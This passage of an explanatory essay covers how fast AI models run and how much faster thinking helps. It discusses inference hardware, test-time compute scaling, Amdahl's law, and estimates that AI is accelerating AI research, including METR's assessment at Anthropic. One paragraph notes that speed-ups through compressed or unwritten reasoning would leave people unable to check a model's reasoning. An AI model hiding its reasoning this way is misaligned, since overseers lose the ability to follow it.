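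Kimi is an example of how much hardware this takes. It has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Those weights belong to "experts", groups of weights that the model selects according to the text, but all the experts have to be loaded because any of them may be selected. At four bits each, a trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, or at least twelve wafers, and Cerebras uses about twenty. It puts all the experts of a given layer on the same wafer, so the heaviest data traffic stays within that wafer. While one layer processes one user's token, the other layers process other users' tokens.

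The speed still rises by far less than the bandwidth, and the faster hardware has less capacity for large models. A Cerebras director told VentureBeat that the company could not offer half a dozen other large models alongside Kimi. Groq's chips are even more limited, with about 230 megabytes of memory each, so Llama 3 70B at full precision would need more than 600 of them. *The Sol Also Rises* speculates that OpenAI designed Sol to fit on Cerebras wafers and accepted a less intelligent model as a result.

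OpenAI has since sped up a stronger model on ordinary GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs at up to eight times the speed of the standard service, helped by software that OpenAI's own models optimised.

The 17,000 tokens a second come from a different kind of chip. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds one model into the hardware. Each token takes 59 microseconds, less than the fixed delays of nine exchanges in an H100 cluster. But the model is probably the least capable in the table, because it has only eight billion weights, dates from July 2024 and runs at reduced precision.

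### Why words per second is a poor measure of thought

Speech rate depends on how fast people can move their mouths and how fast listeners can follow. Someone reading out a shopping list and someone explaining a proof may speak equally fast, even though the proof took years to find. Much human thought also involves no words, as when a driver judges a gap in traffic.

Tokens are also a poor unit for measuring how fast a model thinks. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for the word "the" as for the token that settles a difficult question, and some of what it writes contributes nothing. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) trained small translation models, some of which wrote out their reasoning first, and found that the extra tokens lowered translation quality by about one percentage point and increased the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims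 better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than before. A model that needs fewer tokens reaches its answers sooner, even if it generates them at the same speed.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. According to Er, Ultrafast Sol produces tokens 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Sol was seven times as fast, taking 11 hours to Fable's 78 with similar accuracy.

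Some systems don't produce tokens one after another. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a passage of blanks and fills in many of them at once in each of a series of runs. Willison timed it at more than 500 tokens a second. If such a model finishes a 500-token passage in ten runs, it takes ten dependent steps where an ordinary model would take 500, so its output rate is a poor measure of its serial speed.

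Counting dependent steps inside the hardware avoids some of these difficulties. At 150 tokens a second, close to the most that Erdil's full model allows on H100s, Llama 3 70B completes 48,000 multiplications in a row every second, while a chain of neurons can fire at most 200 spikes in a row. The ratio is 240, close to the figure for Sol and speech, but each multiplication uses about 200 million weights and may do more or less than a spike does. Both comparisons suggest that large models are currently hundreds of times faster than people, but either could be off by more than a factor of ten.

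### How much room is left

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the technology of 2025 was far from its limits. He starts from a task that a Cerebras system finished in 1,500 milliseconds and guesses that money and engineering could reduce this to about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150. He lists ten ways to save time, each with a drawback, but doesn't estimate how much time each would save.

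Several ways to speed up a model involve writing fewer tokens, so the gains would not show up in tokens per second. A model could use a programming language designed for machines, with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes a handful of tokens. It could also leave unnecessary words out of its written reasoning, or learn to do the same reasoning in a few runs without putting it into words. However, non-experts would struggle to read the programs, and people could not check reasoning that was never written down.

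An operator can also speed up a system by duplicating work. Several copies of a model could try short lines of reasoning at the same time, with another copy picking the best, or a system could prepare replies to a user's likely answers before the user responds. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, and the operator uses only one of them.

Changing the model itself to gain speed keeps running costs lower but may reduce accuracy. Halving the precision of the weights cuts the time per token by only about 20% in Erdil's calculations. Using fewer, wider layers could save more time, because each layer adds delays. By his approximate formula, a model with a quarter as many layers, each twice as wide, would have the same number of weights and run about 2.5 times faster, but it would have only a quarter as many steps in which to work out each token.

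The remaining ideas concern hardware. Faster clocks need more power and cooling, and they don't shorten the wait for messages between chips. Gwern's most extreme design runs at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant and would burn up the moment the cooling failed. Building a model's weights into a chip is already practical. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B about nine times faster than the 1,800 tokens a second Cerebras reached with the same model in 2024, partly because it uses lower precision. Changing the model requires replacing the chip. The last idea, computing with light instead of electricity, would require entirely different hardware.

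A factor of 150 is plausible for a small model on a narrow task, but multiplying the separate gains won't produce it because some of them overlap. Lower precision and built-in weights both reduce the time spent on reading, so a system that already has one gains less from the other. Still, software improvements let Cerebras raise the speed of Llama 3.1 70B from 450 tokens a second to about 2,000 between August and October 2024.

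Gwern doubts that anyone will need a complicated program within a few milliseconds. He is more interested in contests against slower opponents. A robot hand with a fast enough camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors against a human, because the camera detects the shape the human hand is forming in time for the robot to form the one that beats it.

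## How much ability extra thinking time buys

A machine that runs a hundred times faster can take a hundred times as many steps of thought before a deadline. To measure how much extra steps improve an answer, researchers vary test-time compute, the amount of computation a trained system uses to answer.

They usually find that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount:

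score = a + b · log₂(compute)

In the formula score = a + b log₂(compute), a is the score with one unit of compute and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from one minute of thought to two therefore helps as much as going from one year to two. A hundredfold speed-up is about 6.6 doublings. If a system scores 40% and each doubling adds three points, the speed-up raises its score to about 60%. Another 20 points would take a further hundredfold speed-up, to ten thousand times the original speed. The formula must eventually fail, since no score can exceed 100%.

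### Search time in games

Game-playing programs are convenient for measuring the effect of extra thinking time, because they can search for longer before each move and the result is a win or a loss. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs ran AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the moves that could follow. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

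Ten times more training added about 500 points, until play was close to perfect. On the largest board, this improved play as much as about 15 times more search. These figures imply that each doubling of search time added roughly 130 points, enough to win two games in three against the same program at its old speed. A hundredfold speed-up would add about 850 points, and the faster copy would win more than 99% of games against the slower one. The slower copy would need about fifty times more training to catch up.

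These gains have a limit. When Jones increased the number of positions a trained network searched from one to 512, its rating rose steeply and then levelled off. A program 200 points short of perfect play can't gain more than 200 points from any speed-up.

The logarithm can also make the gains look smaller than they are, because adding a fixed number of Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for training on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rise with the logarithm of compute but playing strength expressed as odds rises as a power of compute. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends partly on whether strength is measured in ratings or in odds.

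Jones compares the Hex results to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three, and one with a hundred times as many wins 100 times in 101. The draws can be made at the same time, so in this lottery a hundred slow machines would do as well as one machine a hundred times as fast.

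### Reasoning models with larger budgets

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, so its thinking time can be roughly measured by the number of tokens it writes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a way to control this number. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the marker that ends it and asks for an answer. To lengthen the thinking, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to recheck what it has written.

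McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested much larger budgets. Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests, with ten attempts at each task. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could submit many answers, and on most of the tests an attempt succeeded if any answer was right. In half the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether it was right.

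The table shows how much scores rose between the budget that evaluators typically use and the largest budget in the experiment. The last two columns give the gain per doubling of the budget and the gain that a hundredfold increase would bring at that rate.

| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Per doubling | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 | 23 |
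| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

On these figures, a hundredfold speed-up could add between almost zero and 23 points. The individual rates are rough. The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, and the TerminalBench figure on less than half a doubling, although all six models were still improving at the largest budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. The budgets also count text that the models read, so doubling the tokens does not exactly double the thinking.

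Extra compute looks more valuable when ability is measured by the length of task a model can finish. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a skilled person would need for the cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that time from about two hours to 14. Task length therefore grew sevenfold with 20 times the compute, or about 57% per doubling. If that rate continued, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise it from two hours to 40. One of the institute's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

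Earlier models made much less use of extra compute. AISI found that many of them soon stopped improving because they lost track of their progress, could not recover from failures and planned badly over long tasks. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that training also set a limit. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a training task might gain nothing from a million tokens later. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had this limit, and that developers learned to get past it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much compute developers used on each training task. Extra thinking beyond the training limit may also add less ability. If it adds half as much, a hundredfold speed-up adds half of what the earlier trend would predict.

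### Where longer thinking stops helping

Easy questions need few steps. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) cut off a model's thinking at different lengths on two sets of routine mathematics problems. With the smallest budget, 256 tokens, the model reached at least 95% of the accuracy it had with no limit. On harder problems from the AIME mathematics contest, accuracy never settled, because some attempts failed to reach a conclusion at any budget.

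A larger thinking budget also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the budget eightfold, from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. But at a medium setting the models used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so the experiment shows little about the effect of eight times more thinking.

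Other questions depend on facts that a model may or may not have learned in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking did not reliably improve answers to such questions and sometimes made the answers worse.

Longer thinking can make models less accurate on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant puzzles or computer code, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason at length, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant puzzles and about 80% with irrelevant code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.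 OpenAI's o3, however, improved with more thinking when the distraction was code.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most in the experiment, from 70% to 30% with five puzzles, but this result is harder to interpret. The drop appeared when the researchers let the model choose how long to think and compared its shorter and longer responses to the same question, but not when they set the thinking budget themselves. The model may have written more because it was already confused, in which case the extra thinking did not cause the errors. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

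### One long attempt or many short ones

An operator can spend the same compute on one long chain of thought or on several independent attempts followed by a choice between them. Only the long chain requires fast hardware, since the attempts can run side by side. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, but if each has a one-in-a-million chance, a hundred give only a one-in-ten-thousand chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once the easy problems have been solved, each new one often requires exponentially more compute. Someone must also recognise the correct attempt. Choosing the most common answer works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than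 any particular wrong one.

Experiments at equal compute have produced conflicting results on whether models do better by building on earlier attempts or by making independent ones. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three sets of reasoning problems. Building each attempt on the previous one outperformed a majority vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found the opposite in tests where two models revised their answers up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts were much more likely to include a correct answer. That measure favours variety, because the model does not have to identify which answer is correct.

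Short attempts also have an advantage when time is limited. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip their usual reasoning, produce many solutions at once and select one. This beat reasoning methods that took about as long, and even a single full-length chain of thought that took much longer. Repeated sampling did much worse in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested models on long sequences of simple operations. Voting among attempts was barely better than a single attempt without reasoning, while a written chain of thought with the same number of tokens improved results greatly.

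McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that the task explains much of the disagreement. They compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each, and counted a success if any run succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did better with one long run. Dividing the budget helped only if each run was long enough to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and nine or ten million on FrontierMath.

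An operator could get much of the extra score on the exam without faster hardware, by running more copies. On all five tests, newer models gained less than older ones from dividing the budget, so a long uninterrupted chain of reasoning may be becoming more valuable.

### Problems that need their steps in order

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a problem in which the order of steps matters. A model gets a shuffled list of which numbered points are neighbours on two long paths, along with one end of a path and the far ends of both, and must say which far end belongs to the same path. Looking up neighbours one after another solves the problem in slightly fewer lookups than the length of the path. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a method that makes fewer than about half that many lookups is right exactly half the time. A chain of reasoning that short is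 therefore no better than a guess, and voting among such chains did not help in tests on reasoning models.

A second version adds junctions. At each one, a short route and a long route lead to the next junction, and a third route is a dead end. The researchers trained small language models on these mazes. A model that had learned to write down only the shortest path could not tell which turning to take, so it succeeded about as often as random guessing. With five junctions, a random guess succeeds one time in 768, so a 95% chance of success would take about 2,300 attempts. A model that wrote out its whole search, including the wrong turnings, solved every maze. Going from five junctions to ten makes a lucky guess 1,024 times rarer but only about doubles the length of the written search.

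The proof assumes that each step of a chain of thought can look up only one point's neighbours, which simplifies how language models work. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once a chain is long enough for the problem, it is better to use extra compute for more attempts than for a longer chain.

Independent attempts are also the weakest form of parallel work. A team that shared its results could trace a path of a thousand points in about ten rounds, by joining neighbouring points into short stretches and then joining those into longer ones. Nobody knows such a shortcut for some other problems, such as applying a scrambling function to its own output a million times, and on these problems faster hardware is hardest to replace with parallel work.

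### Quick people and intelligent people

To test whether mentally quicker people are also more intelligent, psychologists use tasks that, according to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, anyone could solve given enough time, such as pressing the button that matches a light. Speed on almost all these tasks correlates moderately with general intelligence. According to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, a single simple mental task in early studies typically shared about 10% of its variance with an intelligence test, a correlation of about 0.3. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* combined several tasks and found correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 between general processing speed and reasoning scores. It notes that these may be too high, because the reasoning tests had time limits that rewarded speed.

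Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* describes Arthur Jensen's proposal that speed in basic mental operations contributes to performance on every kind of intelligence test. *Binet's Error* explains this theory by comparing people to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. The main rival theory attributes general intelligence to control over one's own thinking, such as the ability to ignore distractions. Others emphasise working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. These explanations may overlap, because a quick thinker can process and refresh information before it fades.

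*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* analysed test results from 1,176 young adults. Those with higher intelligence scores were faster on simple tasks but took longer to reach correct answers on a test of complex reasoning. They may have taken longer because they reached harder questions, or because they avoided settling on an answer too early.

None of this shows what would happen if one person's whole mind ran faster. The studies compare different people, whose brains differ in many ways besides speed and whose reaction times differ by far less than a factor of a hundred. If quick thinkers do well because they finish a thought before its parts fade from memory, speeding up the whole brain would not help, because the memories would fade faster too and the person could hold no more in mind than before.

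Extra time on a test is a closer comparison, because the same mind gets more steps. On a simple speed task, everyone can get full marks with enough time. On a hard reasoning test, extra time helps with questions the person had not reached or finished, but not with those that need an idea the person would never have. Someone sped up a hundredfold could also use pen and paper to make up for a limited memory, so an ordinary test would not measure everything they might achieve.

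### Sooner, or out of reach

Once extra thinking no longer raises the score, faster hardware only delivers the same answer sooner. Er reports that on GDPval, a test of professional work, the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the standard version, with no loss of quality. If more thinking would still raise the score, a faster machine also gives a better answer by a given deadline, though a slower one could eventually produce an equally good answer.

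Faster hardware alone won't solve some problems, because the system lacks something other than time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a set of puzzle games. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI ran it with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long.

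## Delays that faster thinking does not remove

Even when a problem needs only more thought, the work around it usually includes waiting. A chemist waits for a reaction to finish, and an AI researcher waits for a model to train. Faster thinking shortens the time between these waits but not the waits themselves.

Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors bring limited gains because parts of a program must run in order. If a share p of a task becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

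S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. If a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results, then p, the share spent thinking, is 0.9. A mind that runs 50 times faster does the thinking in 1.8 days but still waits 10, so it finishes in 11.8 days, about 8.5 times faster than before. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes eight seconds and the project still takes ten days. However fast thought becomes, the overall speedup S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is 10.

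| Share of the work that is thinking | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

If half the time a task takes is spent waiting, thinking ten times faster already brings most of the possible benefit. Much higher speeds are worth having only if nearly all the time is spent thinking. Yudkowsky's contrast between pure mathematics and particle physics is about how much of the work is thinking.

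### Changing the work to suit a faster mind

The formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on how people with slow minds chose to do the work. They often run an experiment because it is quicker than working out the answer. A fast thinker would work out more of the answers instead. If the ten days of waiting in the example were five experiments of two days each, a fast thinker might do twice as much planning and need only two of them. The 180 days of thought would take 3.6 days and the experiments four, so the project would go 13 times faster than the original, which is above the formula's ceiling of 10. Thought alone cannot supply every fact, however, and if one two-day experiment is unavoidable, the project can go at most 50 times faster.

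Economists describe this kind of flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one activity makes up for less of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a standard formula that includes it. In the symbols above, the total speed-up is

U = [p · k^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, which gives a speed-up of 8.5 when p is 0.9 and k is 50. If σ is 0.5, the speed-up rises to 19, and the limit it approaches as k grows rises from 10 to 100. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches k^p, which is about 34 for these values and has no limit as k grows.

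Kwa applies the formula to a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If their other work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would have to keep pace. The rise was well above that limit, so researchers must have changed how they work. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, and that coding tools alone have made each researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

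His colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions, and lines of code are a doubtful measure of useful work. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. After correcting for that, the increase is still 4.4-fold, above the limit of two. More seriously, researchers may be writing code of little value because writing it has become easy and enjoyable. The extra code would then be evidence that they spend their time differently, but not that this got them past the bottleneck.

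### Thirty fast copies of every researcher

AI research combines thinking with long computer runs, so the two can be hard to separate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster, which would give the company 900 times as much mental labour. In this scenario, the copies had their own computing power, and the computing power available for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

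Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One described a backlog of experiments already waiting for computers, which more thinking would not clear. Another pointed to data from the physical world, since thinking faster does not make a robot or a fusion reactor produce results sooner. A further worry was that dividing the work among engineers can slow a project down as it grows, because they have to review one another's code.

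The researchers also described ways that thinking could replace experiments. The copies could catch mistakes before a run started, stop unpromising runs early and test more ideas on small models. But small models are not always a reliable guide. For example, training on human ratings works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve their much smaller predecessors. Estimates of the speedup in experimental work from better design ranged from 10% to fivefold.

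The table converts the researchers' estimates of overall progress into speed-ups. Each figure compares how long some amount of progress would normally take with how long it would take in the scenario.

| Researcher | Next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Next 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 |

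Forethought summarises the range of estimates as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up. If only the thirtyfold gain in speed mattered and p were fixed, a twofold speed-up would mean that thinking takes up 52% of AI research, and a twentyfold one would mean 98%, with waiting taking up the rest. The five also disagreed about whether the gain would grow or shrink over time. One expected diminishing returns after the easy improvements had been made. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind present language models, and thought that abundant labour would bring it sooner.

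The interviews are inconclusive because they covered only five people, drawn from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought thinks these people's views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also combines speed with copies, so the answers don't show what either would achieve alone.

### A company with one week and a company with fifty years

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, with Lifland, asks how much an AI company would lose if its researchers had less time, and argues that a company with more time should gain about as much. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, equal to ten million H100 processors running for a year.

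| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | None above NormalCorp's median | Normal mix | All world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress on algorithms. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects at least a tenfold speed-up, and his best guess is about 20. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why slowing researchers down would hurt progress so much more than speeding them up would help it.

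AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. Only part of that speedup comes from faster thinking. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and better coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker models account for some of the rest. The AI researchers would therefore think at most about 17 times faster than people.

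The analogy also leaves out the delays that matter most here. With fifty real years, AutomatedCorp could spend five training a single model. The company it represents has only one calendar year, and a two-month training run would feel like more than eight years to researchers thinking 50 times faster. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore AutomatedCorp's advantage. To do so, they have to imagine fifty years of work on chips that seem to run 50 times slower than the ones they know. This is difficult, and readers who fail to do it will overestimate the gain.

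He discusses several other reasons why the loss might be larger than the gain. People get little done in a week because starting a project takes up much of it. Losing the best researchers may hurt more than raising everyone else to their level would help. A company may also have already balanced its staff and computers, like a farmer who has the right amount of water for a field. A hundredth as much would ruin the wheat, but a hundred times as much would hardly help.

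Greenblatt doubts that any such balance is narrow, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-millionfold in twelve years and remained useful. But that growth was gradual, and researchers adapted their methods along the way. SlowCorp would suddenly have the equivalent of 650,000 H100s for each employee. If AI companies had always worked with that much computing power per employee, they would have developed methods suited to it, and SlowCorp would probably lose less. Greenblatt's inferred gain for AutomatedCorp would then be smaller too.

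His broadest answer is to imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median. They could raise all these objections to the idea that human speed would help them, and they would be wrong. He sees no reason to treat the human level as special without specific evidence that returns start to fall there. This is a good answer to a general suspicion that bottlenecks must exist somewhere, but it would not rebut measurements of how long researchers wait. Greenblatt accepts that experiments could show the gain and the loss to be unequal.

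### Fast workers compared with extra workers

AutomatedCorp has both faster staff and more staff, but making researchers 50 times faster is not worth the same as having 50 times as many. A researcher who becomes 50 times faster does 50 times as much thinking in a day without having to brief anyone new. Fifty researchers have to divide the problem, wait for one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

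Economists often represent this loss with an exponent, λ. Having N times as many workers is worth the same as making the existing ones N^λ times faster. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If it is 0.4, a harsh penalty, fifty times as many workers are worth about a fivefold gain in speed (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

| Exponent | Speed gain equal to 50 times more workers | Increase in workers equal to 50 times more speed |
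|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 270 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 18,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 460,000 |

Greenblatt assumes that the penalty gets worse as a company grows. His numbers imply an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and about 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. This is why he gives AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff but SlowCorp a fifth of it. With these exponents, each difference in staff corresponds to a factor of about three.

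AutomatedCorp's labour is therefore worth about 160 times NormalCorp's (50 from speed × 3.2 from extra staff). Greenblatt guesses that actual progress is only 20 times faster, because the supply of computing power stays the same. According to Kwa, Greenblatt has since suggested that progress is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, that gives 160^0.55, or about 16, which is close to his original guess even without counting the better staff.

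### Whether research can be divided without limit

With a fixed exponent, extra workers always help. Even with an exponent of 0.4, a million times more researchers would have the same effect as a 250-fold gain in speed. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

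Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a factor that the usual models of growth omit, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory's production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that lets teams of AI agents work together. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing their work. This limits how many researchers can contribute at any given time, though better tools can raise the limit.

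The ceiling matters most once AI systems do all the AI research. Better algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **Tools for dividing research improve at least as fast as the research effort grows.** The ceiling never becomes a constraint, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
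- **The tools improve faster than technology in general, but more slowly than the research effort.** Progress still accelerates without a fixed limit, but takes longer to do so.
- **The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Trammell does not say which case is most likely, since hardly anyone has studied how fast such tools improve. He expects a large one-off gain when AI systems replace people, because a new copy of a model doesn't need years of training and can read everyone's notes. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

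The ceiling comes from both coordination and what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. A model learns in steps, and each step adjusts the weights from the previous one. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, and up to a point it can divide each step among more chips. Past that point, only faster hardware makes a given run finish sooner. If chips and the connections between them were twice as fast, a 100-day run would take 50 days.

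Replacing human researchers with faster AI ones speeds up the thinking in AI research but not the experiments, so by Amdahl's law the experiments limit the overall speedup. Faster chips can speed up both, because the AI researchers and their experiments run on the same kind of hardware. Only work outside the computer then remains slow, such as the manufacturing that would limit Chalmers's speed explosion.

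### The measured pace at Anthropic

Until recently, almost all the evidence about these delays came from guesses and models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead uses internal company data. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests with checkable answers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies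 are included. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. He also reports that Greenblatt, who expected full automation to bring a twentyfold speed-up, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

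Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must have grown by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times.

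Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which she stresses is different from having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a gain by hiring any number of people. But her figure depends heavily on the model. Using Greenblatt's exponents and leaving out Cotra's other adjustments, Kwa calculates that a 3.5-fold gain in labour would be enough to double the pace.

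We also can't tell from one doubling of progress how close the ceiling is. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that AI had sped them up as much as 12 times, although METR gave these answers little weight. If they were right and progress had doubled, Amdahl's law would put p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, at 0.55 and the ceiling at 2.2, so almost no further gain would be possible. A power law with an exponent of 0.28 fits the same two numbers but predicts another doubling once researchers are 144 times faster. Later measurements would be needed to tell which model fits better.

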